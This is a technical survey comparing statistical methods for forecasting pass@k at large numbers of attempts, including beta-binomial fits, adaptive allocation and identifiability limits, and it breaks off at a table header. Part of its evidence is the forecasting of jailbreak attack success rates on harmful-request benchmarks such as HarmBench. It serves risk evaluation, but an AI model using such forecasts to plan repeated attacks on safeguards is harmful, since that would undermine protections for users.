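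4. **Hold out the top of the range.** Fit the line using 10 attempts per problem and forecast pass@90, then compare the result with the other 90 attempts. Separate attempts are better than separate points on one curve, whose errors are related. The forecast here is 0.28 and the true value is 0.48, so the line already fails over a factor of nine. If it had passed, that would support extending a line over a similar factor, but not from 100 attempts to a million.

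A forecast that fails any of these checks needs a later fitting range, a different formula or wider error bars. A forecast can pass all four and still be wrong. Singh and Singh proved that many distributions of success rates give the same pass@k values up to k = n but different values beyond it.

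## Comparing the methods on the exponent

A line fit can estimate the tail exponent only where the curve has already reached its final slope. A distribution fit can estimate it earlier, because it uses the success counts to estimate how success rates are distributed over problems, and the shape of that distribution near zero gives the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues found the distribution fit about ten times as accurate as the line fit on synthetic data. That advantage depends on the fitted family having the right tail, and a more accurate exponent doesn't always give a better forecast.

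### How a distribution fit works

1. Keep the number of successes s and the number of attempts n for each problem, instead of averaging them into a curve.
2. Choose a family of distributions for the success rates, such as the Beta family, and find the member that makes the observed counts most probable.
3. Read the tail exponent from the fitted distribution, or compute pass@K by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^K over it.

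With the Beta family, the second step has a simple formula. A problem with success rate p has s successes in n attempts with probability C(n, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(n − s). Averaging this over a Beta(α, β) distribution gives the beta-binomial probability

Pr(s) = C(n, s)·B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)·Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The beta-binomial fit multiplies these probabilities over all problems and picks the α and β that make the product largest. Since a Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the fitted α is the estimate of the tail exponent.

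Problems with no observed success need no special treatment. Each contributes B(α, n + β)/B(α, β), the probability that a problem from the distribution fails n times in a row. Under this formula, such a problem can still have a nonzero success rate, and n can differ between problems.

The next table shows why counts are informative. It gives the expected results for 100 attempts at each of 100 problems, under two distributions that both have a pass@1 of 1%.

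| Successes in 100 attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99), tail exponent 1 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Beta(0.35, 34.65), tail exponent 0.35 | 62 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

Negative-log lines through k = 1 and k = 10 gave these two benchmarks nearly the same exponent, 0.285 and 0.273, even though the second benchmark has more problems with no successes and more with many successes.

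### What the line fit loses

The averaged curve still contains all of this information if it includes every k from 1 to n. The estimated failure rate at k = n is the share of problems with no success. The estimate at k = n − 1 is larger by 1/n times the share with exactly one success, and continuing downwards in k recovers the whole table of counts. A line fit loses information because it reduces the curve to a slope and a height. The share of unsolved problems, which is the most informative about the tail, may then be just one of a hundred fitted points. The likelihood instead weights each count by how strongly it favours one distribution over another.

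This removes the bias if the family is right, but the estimate is noisy. For 100 problems from Beta(1, 99) with 100 attempts each, the standard large-sample formula gives the fitted α a standard deviation of about 0.35 around the true value of 1. The negative-log line through k = 10 and 100 gives 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its typical error is about 0.46, only moderately worse than 0.35. With 1,000 problems, the typical error of the fitted α would fall to 0.11, while the line's would stay at 0.46 because its bias remains.

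### The discretized fit and its flaw

Schaeffer and colleagues used an earlier and cruder version. They grouped the observed frequencies s/n into bins and chose, by maximum likelihood, the distribution whose probability in each bin best matches the observed shares. They used bins because treating each frequency as the problem's success rate and fitting a Beta density directly fails when s = 0, where the density is infinite for α < 1 and zero for α > 1. A problem without a success instead goes into the lowest bin, from 0 to 1/n. The evaluator doesn't know where in that bin its success rate lies, but the fit needs only the number of problems in the bin.

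They also added a third parameter, an upper limit θ on the success rates, because the largest rates in their data were typically 10 to 100 times smaller than 1. According to Kazdan and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the earlier one, the fit estimated this limit first, as

θ̂ = (n + 1)/n · (largest observed frequency).

This estimate is sensible for a uniform distribution but has no such justification for a scaled Beta. It exceeds 1 whenever the model solves some problem on every attempt. Kazdan and colleagues derived a likelihood that estimates θ together with α and β, and found that including θ did not improve predictions. This is likely because a large β already keeps nearly all success rates low.

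Their main criticism is that the discretized fit puts too much weight on success rates near zero. They simulated 10,000 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 attempts at each. The discretized fit gave a distribution with far too many hard problems, while the beta-binomial fit was close to uniform. The excess weight near zero makes the fitted α too small, here below the true value of 1.

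Kazdan and colleagues blame bins that are too wide at small success rates, but the upper edge of the lowest bin also matters. In their simulation, about 1% of problems have no success in 100 attempts. That is the right share for a lowest bin that ends at 0.01. If the bin ended at 0.0001, the fit would still have to place 1% of problems in it, a hundred times too many.

Even with well-placed bins, the discretized fit doesn't account for the randomness of the counts. In the Beta(1, 99) example, a problem with one success in 100 attempts goes into the bin from 0.01 to 0.02, although the average success rate of such problems is only 0.01. With bins of width 0.01 and θ fixed at 1, the fit would give the correct α of about 1, but a β of about 68 instead of 99, so its pass@1 would be 1.4% instead of 1%. The beta-binomial fit avoids this error because it models the counts directly, so there is little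 reason to use the discretized fit now.

### Agreement on measured data

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the least-squares exponent with one from a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which is closely related to the Beta and has a density that also behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. They used all the attempts they had for the seven Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems, and for 2024 frontier models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The two estimates agreed closely for the Pythia models and less closely on HarmBench, where the least-squares exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini.

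In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the sampling procedure explains the weaker agreement. Attempts at a harmful request stopped after a success, whereas a binomial distribution applies when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. The researchers suggest a beta-negative binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures before a given number of successes, with a correction for the limit of 10,000 attempts.

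The beta-binomial likelihood can handle this kind of stopping. If each request enters with its own number of attempts, the likelihoods with and without early stopping differ only by factors that don't contain α or β, so they are maximized by the same values of α and β. Kazdan and colleagues prove this for any rule that chooses the next attempt using only earlier outcomes. Stopping early distorts the observed frequencies and the pass@k estimates at small k, so the line fit may be responsible for at least part of the disagreement, but the comparison alone can't show which estimate was wrong.

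The close agreement on the Pythia data does not show that both estimates were right. Both came from the same counts on the same problems, so an unusually hard sample of problems would affect both. They also measure different things, since a line fit returns the average slope over the measured range and the distribution fit returns the slope at very large k. The two slopes can coincide when a curve is nearly straight, as the Beta(0.35, 34.65) curve was where pass@k exceeded 10%, but they differ on the curves used in the second test.

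### The test with a known exponent

For this test, Schaeffer and colleagues drew success rates from four scaled Beta distributions so that they knew the true exponent. All four had α = 0.15, with β either 3.5 or 5 and the upper limit θ either 0.1 or 0.8. They used 64 or 128 problems, with about 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured the relative error, which is the difference between the estimated and true exponents divided by the true exponent.

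The distribution fit had about a tenth of the relative error of the least-squares line. The reported saving in compute is two to four orders of magnitude, because the line fit would need that many more attempts to be as accurate.

The exponent of 0.15 is very small, which strongly affects the comparison. In the distribution with β = 3.5 and θ = 0.1, about 45% of problems have success rates below one in 10,000, and the average failure rate is still 42% after 10,000 attempts. When the failure rate is this high, −ln pass@k is well above it, so a negative-log line has the wrong slope even without noise. The table gives the exponents of lines fitted to exact values from this distribution.

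| Points used | Negative-log form | Failure-rate form | True tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| k = 100 and 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| k = 1,000 and 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.149 | 0.15 |

The negative-log exponents are 44% to 67% too large. For comparison, someone who knew θ and the exact success rates of 128 problems could estimate α with a standard error of about 9%, or 13% with 64 problems. We would therefore expect the distribution fit to have a large advantage here.

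The compute saving has the same cause. On this distribution, the local exponent of −ln pass@k comes within 10% of 0.15 only after about four million attempts, whereas on the Beta(1, 99) benchmark, where the tail exponent is 1, it is within 5% after 1,000. The saving of two to four orders of magnitude therefore applies to heavy-tailed distributions fitted with the negative-log form, not to every benchmark. Switching to the failure-rate form and fitting only the last factor of ten in k would have removed nearly all of the bias, although the fitted slope would still have a standard deviation of about 19% with 128 problems.

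The small exponent also makes this a poor test for the flaw that Kazdan and colleagues found, the excess weight near zero. They demonstrated it on uniform success rates, where the true exponent is 1. Four distributions with an exponent of 0.15 can't show whether the discretized fit also works when hard problems are less common.

### Fitting the wrong family

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a discretized Kumaraswamy distribution to the same Beta data and report that the method still performed well. This suggests that the choice between two similar families matters little. However, both densities follow a power law near zero with a freely adjustable exponent, so the Kumaraswamy distribution could still match the Beta distribution's tail there despite being the wrong family.

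A benchmark with two kinds of problem is a harder case. In the earlier example, 90% of problems had evenly spread success rates and 10% came from Beta(0.2, 1), which gives a true tail exponent of 0.2. With unlimited problems and unlimited attempts at each, the best-fitting Beta distribution would match the averages of ln p and ln(1 − p), which are −1.40 and −0.93 here. Its α would be about 0.64, more than three times the true exponent.

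The easy problems cause this error. A Beta distribution has only two parameters to describe all success rates, so the easy problems, which make up 90% of the set, largely determine the α that is supposed to describe the hardest ones. More data does not help. Kazdan and colleagues note in their convergence proof that, as attempts accumulate, the fit approaches the best available Beta distribution, whose pass@k need not equal the true pass@k. A line fitted to the failure rate at larger and larger k would eventually give the exponent of 0.2, because the easy problems stop contributing to the failure rate.

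The log-normal spread and the benchmark with impossible problems are even worse for a Beta fit, which would return a positive tail exponent although neither case has one.

### A better exponent and a better forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the methods only on the exponent, and the ranking on pass@K can differ. For example, suppose we forecast pass@k at 100,000 attempts for the synthetic distribution from the table, using exact values up to 10,000. The true value is 70.3%.

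| Forecast | Exponent | pass@100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-log line through k = 1,000 and 10,000 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Negative-log form from k = 10,000, with the true tail exponent | 0.15 | 68.0% |
| Full fitted distribution, if the fit is exact | 0.15 | 70.3% |

The line's exponent is 44% too large, but its forecast is only 1.5 percentage points too high. Putting the correct tail exponent into the same formula makes the forecast worse. Over the next factor of ten in k, −ln pass@k still falls faster than it does in the limit, so the line's steeper slope fits better.

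A distribution fit can avoid this problem by computing pass@K from the whole fitted distribution, including the part that determines the height of the curve. Errors in β and θ therefore affect its forecast too, and the relative error in α does not measure them.

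## Comparing the methods on the success rate at large k

Forecasters usually want to predict pass@K rather than the exponent. Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods on this task and found their beta-binomial fit the most accurate for almost every budget and value of k. But they fitted the line with a formula that can give values above 1, and only their own method included a way to choose where to use its attempts. Feng and colleagues later reported an 86% lower error for a similar fit, but their baseline was not a line fit.

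### The test on three benchmarks

Kazdan and colleagues took records of 10,000 attempts at each problem from CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). They used each method to forecast pass@k from a small random part of a record, then scored the forecasts by their mean squared error against the values computed from all 10,000 attempts.

The paper gives the budgets as 1 to 100 attempts per problem in one passage and as 10 to 10,000 attempts in total in another. The upper limits roughly agree, since 10,000 attempts spread over 128 problems is 78 each, but the lower limits do not, since a total of 10 would leave most problems without any attempt. The paper also gives three ranges for k: 10 to 1,000, 10 to 10,000, and 100 to 10,000. The last is probably the range behind the reported errors, because it comes from the description of the experimental setup and is the most specific.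 If so, forecasts from the largest budget extend to values of k up to about 130 times the number of attempts per problem.

The three methods were the line fit, the discretized fit of Schaeffer and colleagues and the beta-binomial fit. The errors appear as plots and heat maps, and these are the main findings:

- The beta-binomial fit had the lowest error for virtually all budgets and values of k on MATH and CodeContests. For some models, its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than the other methods'.
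- The line fit's forecasts were particularly poor, and Kazdan and colleagues capped many of them at 1.
- The discretized fit did better than the uncapped line fit but consistently forecast too little success at large k.

If a method's mean squared error is ten times lower, its typical error is only about three times smaller, because the errors are squared. For example, a method that misses by 3 percentage points instead of 10 has a mean squared error about 11 times lower.

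The discretized fit puts too much weight on success rates near zero and, as expected, underestimates pass@k. But Schaeffer and colleagues had used the fit only to estimate the exponent. Kazdan and colleagues extended it to pass@k by averaging over the fitted distribution, so the underestimates are little evidence of how well it estimates the exponent.

The results on harmful requests are harder to interpret than those on MATH and CodeContests, and are therefore weaker evidence. The paper credits this data to Brown and colleagues and to Hughes and colleagues, and reports 10,000 trials per prompt. However, Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from a different benchmark, HarmBench, and stopped attempting a request soon after its first success. A record that stops early can't supply a success count out of 10,000.

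### The effect of the line's formula

Kazdan and colleagues tested the success-rate form of the line fit rather than the negative-log form of earlier work. How much the choice of form matters depends on the benchmark. The next table uses the two Beta distributions with a pass@1 of 1%. Each line goes through the exact values at k = 10 and k = 100, so the errors come only from the formula.

| | k = 200 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
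|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta(0.35, 34.65), true pass@k** | 0.489 | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Negative-log line | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.861 |
| Success-rate line, capped at 1 | 0.595 | 1 | 1 |
| **Beta(1, 99), true pass@k** | 0.669 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| Negative-log line | 0.623 | 0.820 | 0.944 |
| Success-rate line, capped at 1 | 0.838 | 1 | 1 |

On the first benchmark, which has many very hard problems, the negative-log line is 1.4 percentage points too low at k = 1,000. The capped success-rate line is 30 points too high, so its squared error is about 500 times as large. A tenfold advantage over the success-rate line therefore doesn't show that a distribution fit beats the negative-log line, which is the one people use. On this benchmark, the negative-log line has almost no bias for another method to remove.

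On the second benchmark, the two lines are off by about the same amount at k = 1,000, in opposite directions. At k = 10,000 the capped line is closer, because nearly every problem has been solved and a prediction of 1 is almost right. The choice of formula would therefore have hurt the line fit most on benchmarks where pass@k was still well below 1 at the largest k, such as CodeContests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 problems.

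We can estimate a fairer comparison on the second benchmark, with 100 new problems and 100 attempts at each. At k = 1,000, the negative-log line through k = 10 and 100 has a typical error of 9.9 points, including noise. For the beta-binomial fit, the standard large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 5 points, almost all of it noise. A negative-log line that starts at k = 50 is not much worse, with a typical error of 6.5 points. The example also favours the beta-binomial fit because the success rates follow a Beta distribution, as the fit assumes.

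The small budgets also hurt the line fit because, as Kazdan and colleagues note, power laws typically hold only at large k. Line fits may therefore do better with more attempts. A line fit hardly works with one or two attempts per problem, because one attempt gives a single point and no slope, and two give a line through two noisy points.

### What the adaptive allocation adds

The line fit and the discretized fit received the same number of attempts at every problem. The beta-binomial fit used adaptive allocation, which chooses each attempt by a simple rule:

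1. Find the problems with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of these at random and attempt it.

Every problem starts with zero successes, so the rule first allocates one attempt to each. It then allocates attempts only to the unsolved problems until every problem has been solved once. If the benchmark contains an impossible problem, the rule never returns to the solved ones.

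The winning method therefore had different data as well as a different fit. Suppose that 64 problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the budget is 256 attempts. Equal allocation gives each problem 4 attempts. With the adaptive rule, the share of problems still unsolved after j rounds is about 1/(j + 1), so t rounds cost about

64·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

attempts. This reaches 256 at t = 30, when about two problems are still unsolved. For the same cost, the adaptive rule tries the hardest problems about 30 times each.

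A line fit could also use the data from adaptive attempts. Kazdan and colleagues write that adaptive allocation isn't immediately applicable to regression, which needs the same number of attempts at every problem. But until every problem has been solved once, the share solved within k attempts directly estimates pass@k for every completed round. In the example, this gives a curve up to k = 30 instead of k = 4. The true failure rate at k = 1,000 is 0.10%. A failure-rate line through the expected values at k = 1 and 4 gives a forecast of 0.52%, and one through those at k = 4 and 30 gives 0.13%. The adaptive attempts therefore remove most of the line's bias without changing the fitting method, but the estimate at k = 30 would be very noisy because it depends on about two unsolved problems.

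The adaptive rule helps much less when most problems are hard, because few of them drop out early. Splitting 10,000 attempts equally among 100 problems gives each problem 100 attempts. The adaptive rule would give each unsolved problem about 170 attempts if success rates followed Beta(1, 99), and about 140 if they followed Beta(0.35, 34.65). In the CodeContests example with 87 unsolved problems, the same budget allows at most 115 attempts at each unsolved problem, compared with 71 under equal allocation.

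The paper's synthetic experiments keep the beta-binomial fit and change only the allocation. Adaptive allocation did much better when success rates were uniform, and when one problem had a success rate of 0.0001 and the rest had rates between 0.1 and 0.3. In the second case, with 100 problems and 10,000 attempts, it would use about 550 attempts to solve each easy problem once and could use nearly all the rest on the hard one. When most problems were difficult, adaptive allocation had little or no advantage.

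Another synthetic benchmark had 100 problems, half with a success rate of 0.3 and half impossible, so the true pass@1000 was 0.5. With equal allocation, the forecasts were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, because the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones. The forecasts approached the true value quickly with adaptive allocation.

These experiments separate the effect of the allocation from the effect of the beta-binomial fit, but they include no line fit to compare it with. The uniform case also can't test the choice of distribution family, because a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1.

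Kazdan and colleagues say that the benefit of adaptive allocation alone was difficult to isolate on the real benchmarks. This suggests that it was not the main reason for their method's lower error there. The unusual line formula more likely explains much of their method's advantage over the line fit, but it can't explain the advantage over the discretized fit.

### The theory behind the allocation

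Kazdan and colleagues support adaptive allocation with a theorem about a simpler estimator, which puts each problem's observed frequency into the one-problem formula. For a problem with success rate p and b attempts, the variance of the estimated failure rate at k is about

k²·p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1) / b.

For a fixed total number of attempts, the total variance is smallest when each problem gets attempts in proportion to the square root of p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1), where p is its success rate. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000. Problems with much higher success rates need few attempts because they will almost certainly be solved within k attempts. A problem with a success rate of exactly zero should get no attempts, because its observed success rate is always zero and so has no variance.

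The adaptive rule is consistent with the theorem for easy problems but does the opposite for impossible ones, where it can use most of the budget. That may still be sensible, since a forecaster doesn't know in advance which problems are impossible, and the rule helped in the synthetic example that included them.

The theorem also relies on a large-sample approximation that needs several successes on each problem. At p = 1/(2k), ten successes take 20 times k attempts on average, and with that many attempts there is no need to extrapolate to k. The theorem therefore makes the rule plausible, but the synthetic experiments are better evidence for it at small budgets. Kazdan and colleagues leave the analysis of adaptive allocation with the beta-binomial fit to future work.

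### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their anchored forecast on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automatic judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true attack success rate at k = 1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, made a forecast, and repeated the draw five times.

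The anchored forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline, which underestimates pass@k, puts each request's observed frequency into the one-problem formula. With n = 100 and K = 1,000, a request with a single success gets a forecast of 0.99996, and a request with no success gets zero. The baseline forecast is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100 attempts. This treats the curve as flat from 100 attempts to 1,000, so the 12.04 points are the average rise of the 12 curves over that range.

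This allows a rough comparison with line fits. Hughes and colleagues' line fits also extended their curves by about a factor of ten, and missed by 4.6 points on average across all input types. For text, their error was about a third of the error from assuming a flat curve. The same ratio for the anchored forecast is about a seventh. The comparison favours the anchored forecast, but the models, attacks and values of k all differ, and early stopping distorted the data used for the line fits.

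Feng and colleagues also fitted a line directly in the negative-log form, a method they credit to Hughes and colleagues. They compared it with their other two forecasts in two settings, from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000, and the anchored forecast did best in both. A forecaster choosing between methods would most like to see this comparison in detail, but the paper shows it only in a small chart and gives no numbers in the text. The 86% reduction is relative to a flat curve.

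The paper's introduction gives an error of 1.25 points instead of 1.66, and a reduction of 89.6% instead of 86.2%. The introduction's two figures are consistent, since 1.25 is 89.6% below 12.04, so the discrepancy is more than a mistyped digit. But the paper never explains them, and the 12 errors in its main table average 1.66. A later passage gives errors of 1.8 points for the anchored forecast and 9.4 for the baseline with the same numbers of attempts. The anchored error is similar in all three places, but the improvement ranges from about fivefold to nearly tenfold.

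### Where the anchored forecasts missed

Nine of the 12 anchored forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work. The largest miss was on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. That model's failure rate fell with an average exponent of 0.46 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, while the fitted tail exponent was 0.31.

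For a Beta distribution, the local exponent of the failure rate can't exceed the tail exponent, so either the fitted exponent was too small or the success rates didn't follow a Beta distribution. One possible explanation is that the success rates were log-normal, because the local exponent then keeps rising. In another combination, the true failure rate at k = 1,000 was 0.03%, far below one request in 159 (0.63%), so the few hardest requests determined the slope.

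A test of the Beta assumption partly predicted which forecasts would have larger errors. Feng and colleagues checked whether each fitted distribution could plausibly have produced the observed counts. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, and their forecasts missed by 1.2 points on average. The other three, two clear failures and one marginal case, missed by 2.9 points on average, and the marginal case had the largest error. Twelve combinations that share the same requests are too few to establish a general rule, but the check takes little computation and needs no further attempts.

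The error fell with more attempts per request and with more requests. For forecasts at k = 1,000, the anchored method's average error fell from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200, while the baseline's fell from 14.1 to 5.5. When Feng and colleagues fitted only some of the requests, the error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Forecasts for requests outside the test set are likely to have errors closer to the higher figures, because the main test used the same requests for the forecast and the outcome.

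The average error depended little on how a fixed total of attempts was divided among requests. With about 8,000 attempts, it was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each, 2.19 for 80 with 100 each, and 2.15 for 159 with 50 each. With about 800 attempts, the best of the three choices was 80 requests with 10 attempts each, at 2.98 points. An evaluator limited to a small total can therefore make fewer attempts per request and still get a useful forecast, provided the Beta family fits reasonably well.

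The method also worked with very few attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a forecast from 10 attempts per request gave a success rate of 93.05% at k = 50. The true rate was 93.3%, and the baseline gave 70.6%. The close match is probably partly luck, since a forecast from 20 attempts was less accurate, at 92.4%.

The anchored forecast lost some accuracy when the number of attempts varied from request to request. For forecasts from an average of 50 attempts to k = 200, computing the attack success rate directly from the fitted α and β gave an error 0.8 points lower than anchoring did. At larger k, anchoring was still better by 0.2 points.

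Feng and colleagues also forecast how many attempts it takes to reach an attack success rate of 95%. Three forecasts made from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. The errors are between 4% and 19%, although the largest extrapolation was only by a factor of about 2.4. Small errors in the success rate become larger errors in the number of attempts because the curve is nearly flat near the top. A small exponent means that many more attempts are needed, not that risk rises quickly, as Feng and colleagues write of this result.

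### Other forecasts from fitted success rates

Biroli fitted three models to data from 100 randomly altered versions of each request, with 300 responses sampled per version, and used them to forecast the failure rate for up to 10,000 versions with one response each. The errors in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate (where 0.3 is a factor of two) were 0.15 to 1.30 for a power law, 0.10 to 0.29 for a Beta fit, and 0.02 to 0.09 for the paper's own model, which uses a log-normal distribution of success rates.

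A fitted distribution can also give a separate forecast for each problem. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, study this approach on three sets of programming problems, including CodeContests. They first estimate how success rates vary over the benchmark and then update that distribution with each problem's own results. With a Beta distribution, a problem with s successes in n attempts gets the updated distribution

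Beta(α + s, β + n − s).

For example, with Beta(1, 99) and 100 attempts, a problem with no successes has an 83% chance of being solved in 1,000 new attempts, and a problem with one success has a 97% chance. The baseline of Feng and colleagues would give these chances as 0% and almost 100%, so most of its error comes from the unsolved problems.

This also helps explain why anchoring did well. If the first n attempts at a problem all fail, the fitted distribution gives a probability of R(K)/R(n) that every attempt up to the Kth will fail too. Multiplying this probability by the observed share of unsolved problems gives the anchored forecast that uses the exact Beta formula. Anchoring therefore uses what the evaluator has learned about these particular problems, which helps when the forecast is for the same problems.

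Verine and colleagues found that benchmarks with high pass@1 behaved differently from those with low pass@1. They found that adding a separate share of problems that the model can never solve was particularly informative when many problems had success rates close to zero. A plain Beta distribution lacks this share, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 1 as k grows.

### The comparisons side by side

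Each comparison differs from a direct test of a negative-log line against a beta-binomial fit in at least one way.

| Study | Data | Extrapolation factor | Form of the line fit | Reported errors | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazdan and colleagues | CodeContests, MATH and harmful requests | Up to about 130 with the largest budget | Success-rate form, capped at 1 | Mean squared error of the beta-binomial fit more than 10 times lower for some models | Line formula differs from the one in earlier work; only the winning method allocated attempts adaptively |
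| Feng and colleagues | 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of attack, model and judge | 10 in the main test | Negative-log form, in a side comparison only | 1.66 points for the anchored forecast, 12.04 for the baseline | Main baseline amounts to a flat curve; forecast and outcome use the same requests |
| Biroli | 400 harmful requests, two small Qwen models | 100, in the number of altered versions per request | Power law, described as the usual practice | Error in log10 of the failure rate: 0.15–1.30 for the power law, 0.10–0.29 for the Beta fit, 0.02–0.09 for the paper's model | Fitting data had 300 responses per altered version, so far more than 100 attempts per request; automatic judges disagreed widely; a few very hard requests can dominate at large k |

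## What a small number of attempts cannot determine

Every forecast in these comparisons is for more attempts than were made at each problem, so each one needs an assumption about how success rates are distributed across problems. Adding problems doesn't remove the need for that assumption, as the case of one attempt per problem shows.

Suppose every problem on one benchmark has a success rate of 0.1, while on another benchmark a tenth of the problems have a success rate of 1 and the rest 0. If an evaluator draws problems at random and attempts each one once, about 10% of the attempts will succeed on either benchmark. But pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65 on the first and 0.10 on the second. Even a million problems attempted once each would only make the 10% estimate very precise, and the evaluator still couldn't distinguish the two benchmarks.

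These are the two extreme cases. If the average success rate is 0.1, pass@10 can have any value from 0.10 to 0.65.

A second attempt at each problem distinguishes the two benchmarks, because both attempts succeed on 1% of problems in the first and 10% in the second. This share is the average of p², where p is a problem's success rate. In the first benchmark, the average of p is 0.1 and the average of p² is 0.01, so the success rates have no variance and must all equal 0.1. In the second, both averages are 0.1, which is possible only if every success rate is 0 or 1. Most benchmarks lie between these extremes, where two attempts leave a range of possible values for pass@k at larger k.

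### Why n attempts fix only n moments

The jth moment of the distribution of success rates, m_j, is the average of p^j. It is also the probability that j attempts at a random problem all succeed. With n attempts per problem, the expected share of problems with s successes is the average of C(n, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(n − s). Multiplying this out gives powers of p up to p^n and no higher, so the expected shares depend only on the first n moments. The failure rate at K needs more:

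R(K) = 1 − K·m_1 + C(K, 2)·m_2 − … ± m_K.

When K is larger than n, the counts contain no direct information about the moments from m_(n+1) to m_K. Singh and Singh prove that for every K > n, there are two distributions that give identical counts but different values of pass@K. They also prove that the values of pass@K compatible with the first n moments form a range of positive width unless those moments are exceptional, as in the two cases where a second attempt was enough to determine pass@K. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating higher moments requires more attempts per problem.

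Researchers in other fields have also found this limit. In *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, Lord (1967) showed that a test with n questions determines only n moments of the distribution of ability, even with infinitely many examinees. In *Measuring segregation on small units*, D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot (2017) derived the same limit for French firms with n workers, where p is a firm's probability of hiring from a minority group.

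For even n, the distributions that give the highest and lowest R(K) have only n/2 + 1 different success rates. The one with the highest failure rate includes impossible problems, and the one with the lowest includes problems with p = 1. At n = 2, we can find both by hand. The Beta(1, 99) benchmark has m_1 = 0.01 and m_2 = 0.000198. A benchmark with the same two moments could have 49.5% impossible problems and a success rate of 0.0198 on the rest, which gives a pass@1000 of 0.505. Another could have a success rate of 0.0099 on 99.99% of problems and 1 on the remaining 0.01%, which gives a pass@1000 of almost 1.

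The same calculation for other values of n gives these ranges, assuming unlimited problems.

| Attempts per problem | Compatible pass@1,000 (true: 0.910) | Compatible pass@1,000,000 (true: 0.9999) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 to 1.000 | 0.010 to 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.505 to 1.000 | 0.505 to 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.840 to 0.960 | 0.841 to 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.987 to 1.000 |

Given exact counts from 100 attempts per problem, the possible values of pass@1000 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 9-point bias of the negative-log line through k = 10 and 100 therefore comes from its formula. With the same counts, the failure rate at a million attempts could be anything from practically zero to 1.3%, while the true rate is 0.01%. The upper limit is the largest share of impossible problems that the counts allow.

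### Identical counts, different curves

For n = 64, Singh and Singh construct two distributions of success rates whose failure curves have different shapes. The first spreads success rates evenly between 0 and 1, so its failure rate is 1/(k + 1), a power law at large k. The second has a finite set of success rates, taken from a standard numerical integration rule that matches the first distribution's first 64 moments exactly. A rule with 33 rates is enough, and its smallest rate is about 0.0013. Once nearly all remaining failures come from problems with that rate, the failure rate falls exponentially.

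The two curves are identical up to k = 64. At k = 1,000 they are still close, with failure rates of 0.100% and 0.092%. At k = 10,000 the failure rates are 0.01% and about 0.0000008%, a difference of roughly 12,000 times. With 64 attempts per problem, we could not tell which curve is the true one, no matter how many problems we tested.

A small number of attempts doesn't determine the tail exponent either. In an appendix, Singh and Singh start with the density 2p, whose tail exponent is 2, and add a small ripple that leaves the first n moments unchanged. The new density is slightly above zero at p = 0, so its tail exponent is 1. For n = 64, their construction allows a ripple of up to 0.00023, while the original density rises to 2. The slower power law then overtakes the original one only after roughly 12,000 attempts.

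This example also weakens an old reply to the theorem. Lord argued that true distributions are probably smooth, and that any two smooth distributions with the same first n moments will differ very little when n is above about 15. That argument is reasonable for estimating the overall distribution of ability, but pass@K at large K depends on the density very close to zero, where a difference too small to see on a plot can change the exponent.

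The missing information can matter even when both candidate distributions are ordinary. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which biologists trap animals on five occasions and want to estimate how many they never caught. A Beta distribution of capture probabilities and a logit-normal one (where the log-odds of capture follow a normal distribution) gave practically the same shares of animals caught once, twice and so on. But for every 100 animals caught, the Beta distribution implied 156 uncaught animals and the logit-normal implied 83. Unlike the biologists, an evaluator knows how many problems remain unsolved, but still doesn't know how many of them the model would solve with more attempts.

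### How wide the ranges are on real benchmarks

Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity on the 10,000-attempt data of Brown and colleagues. They treated each observed frequency as the problem's exact success rate and calculated the distribution of success counts expected from infinitely many problems with those rates at n = 16 and n = 64. Then they found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with each distribution.

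| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 16 | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Compatible range, n = 16 | Highest ÷ lowest, n = 16 | Compatible range, n = 64 |
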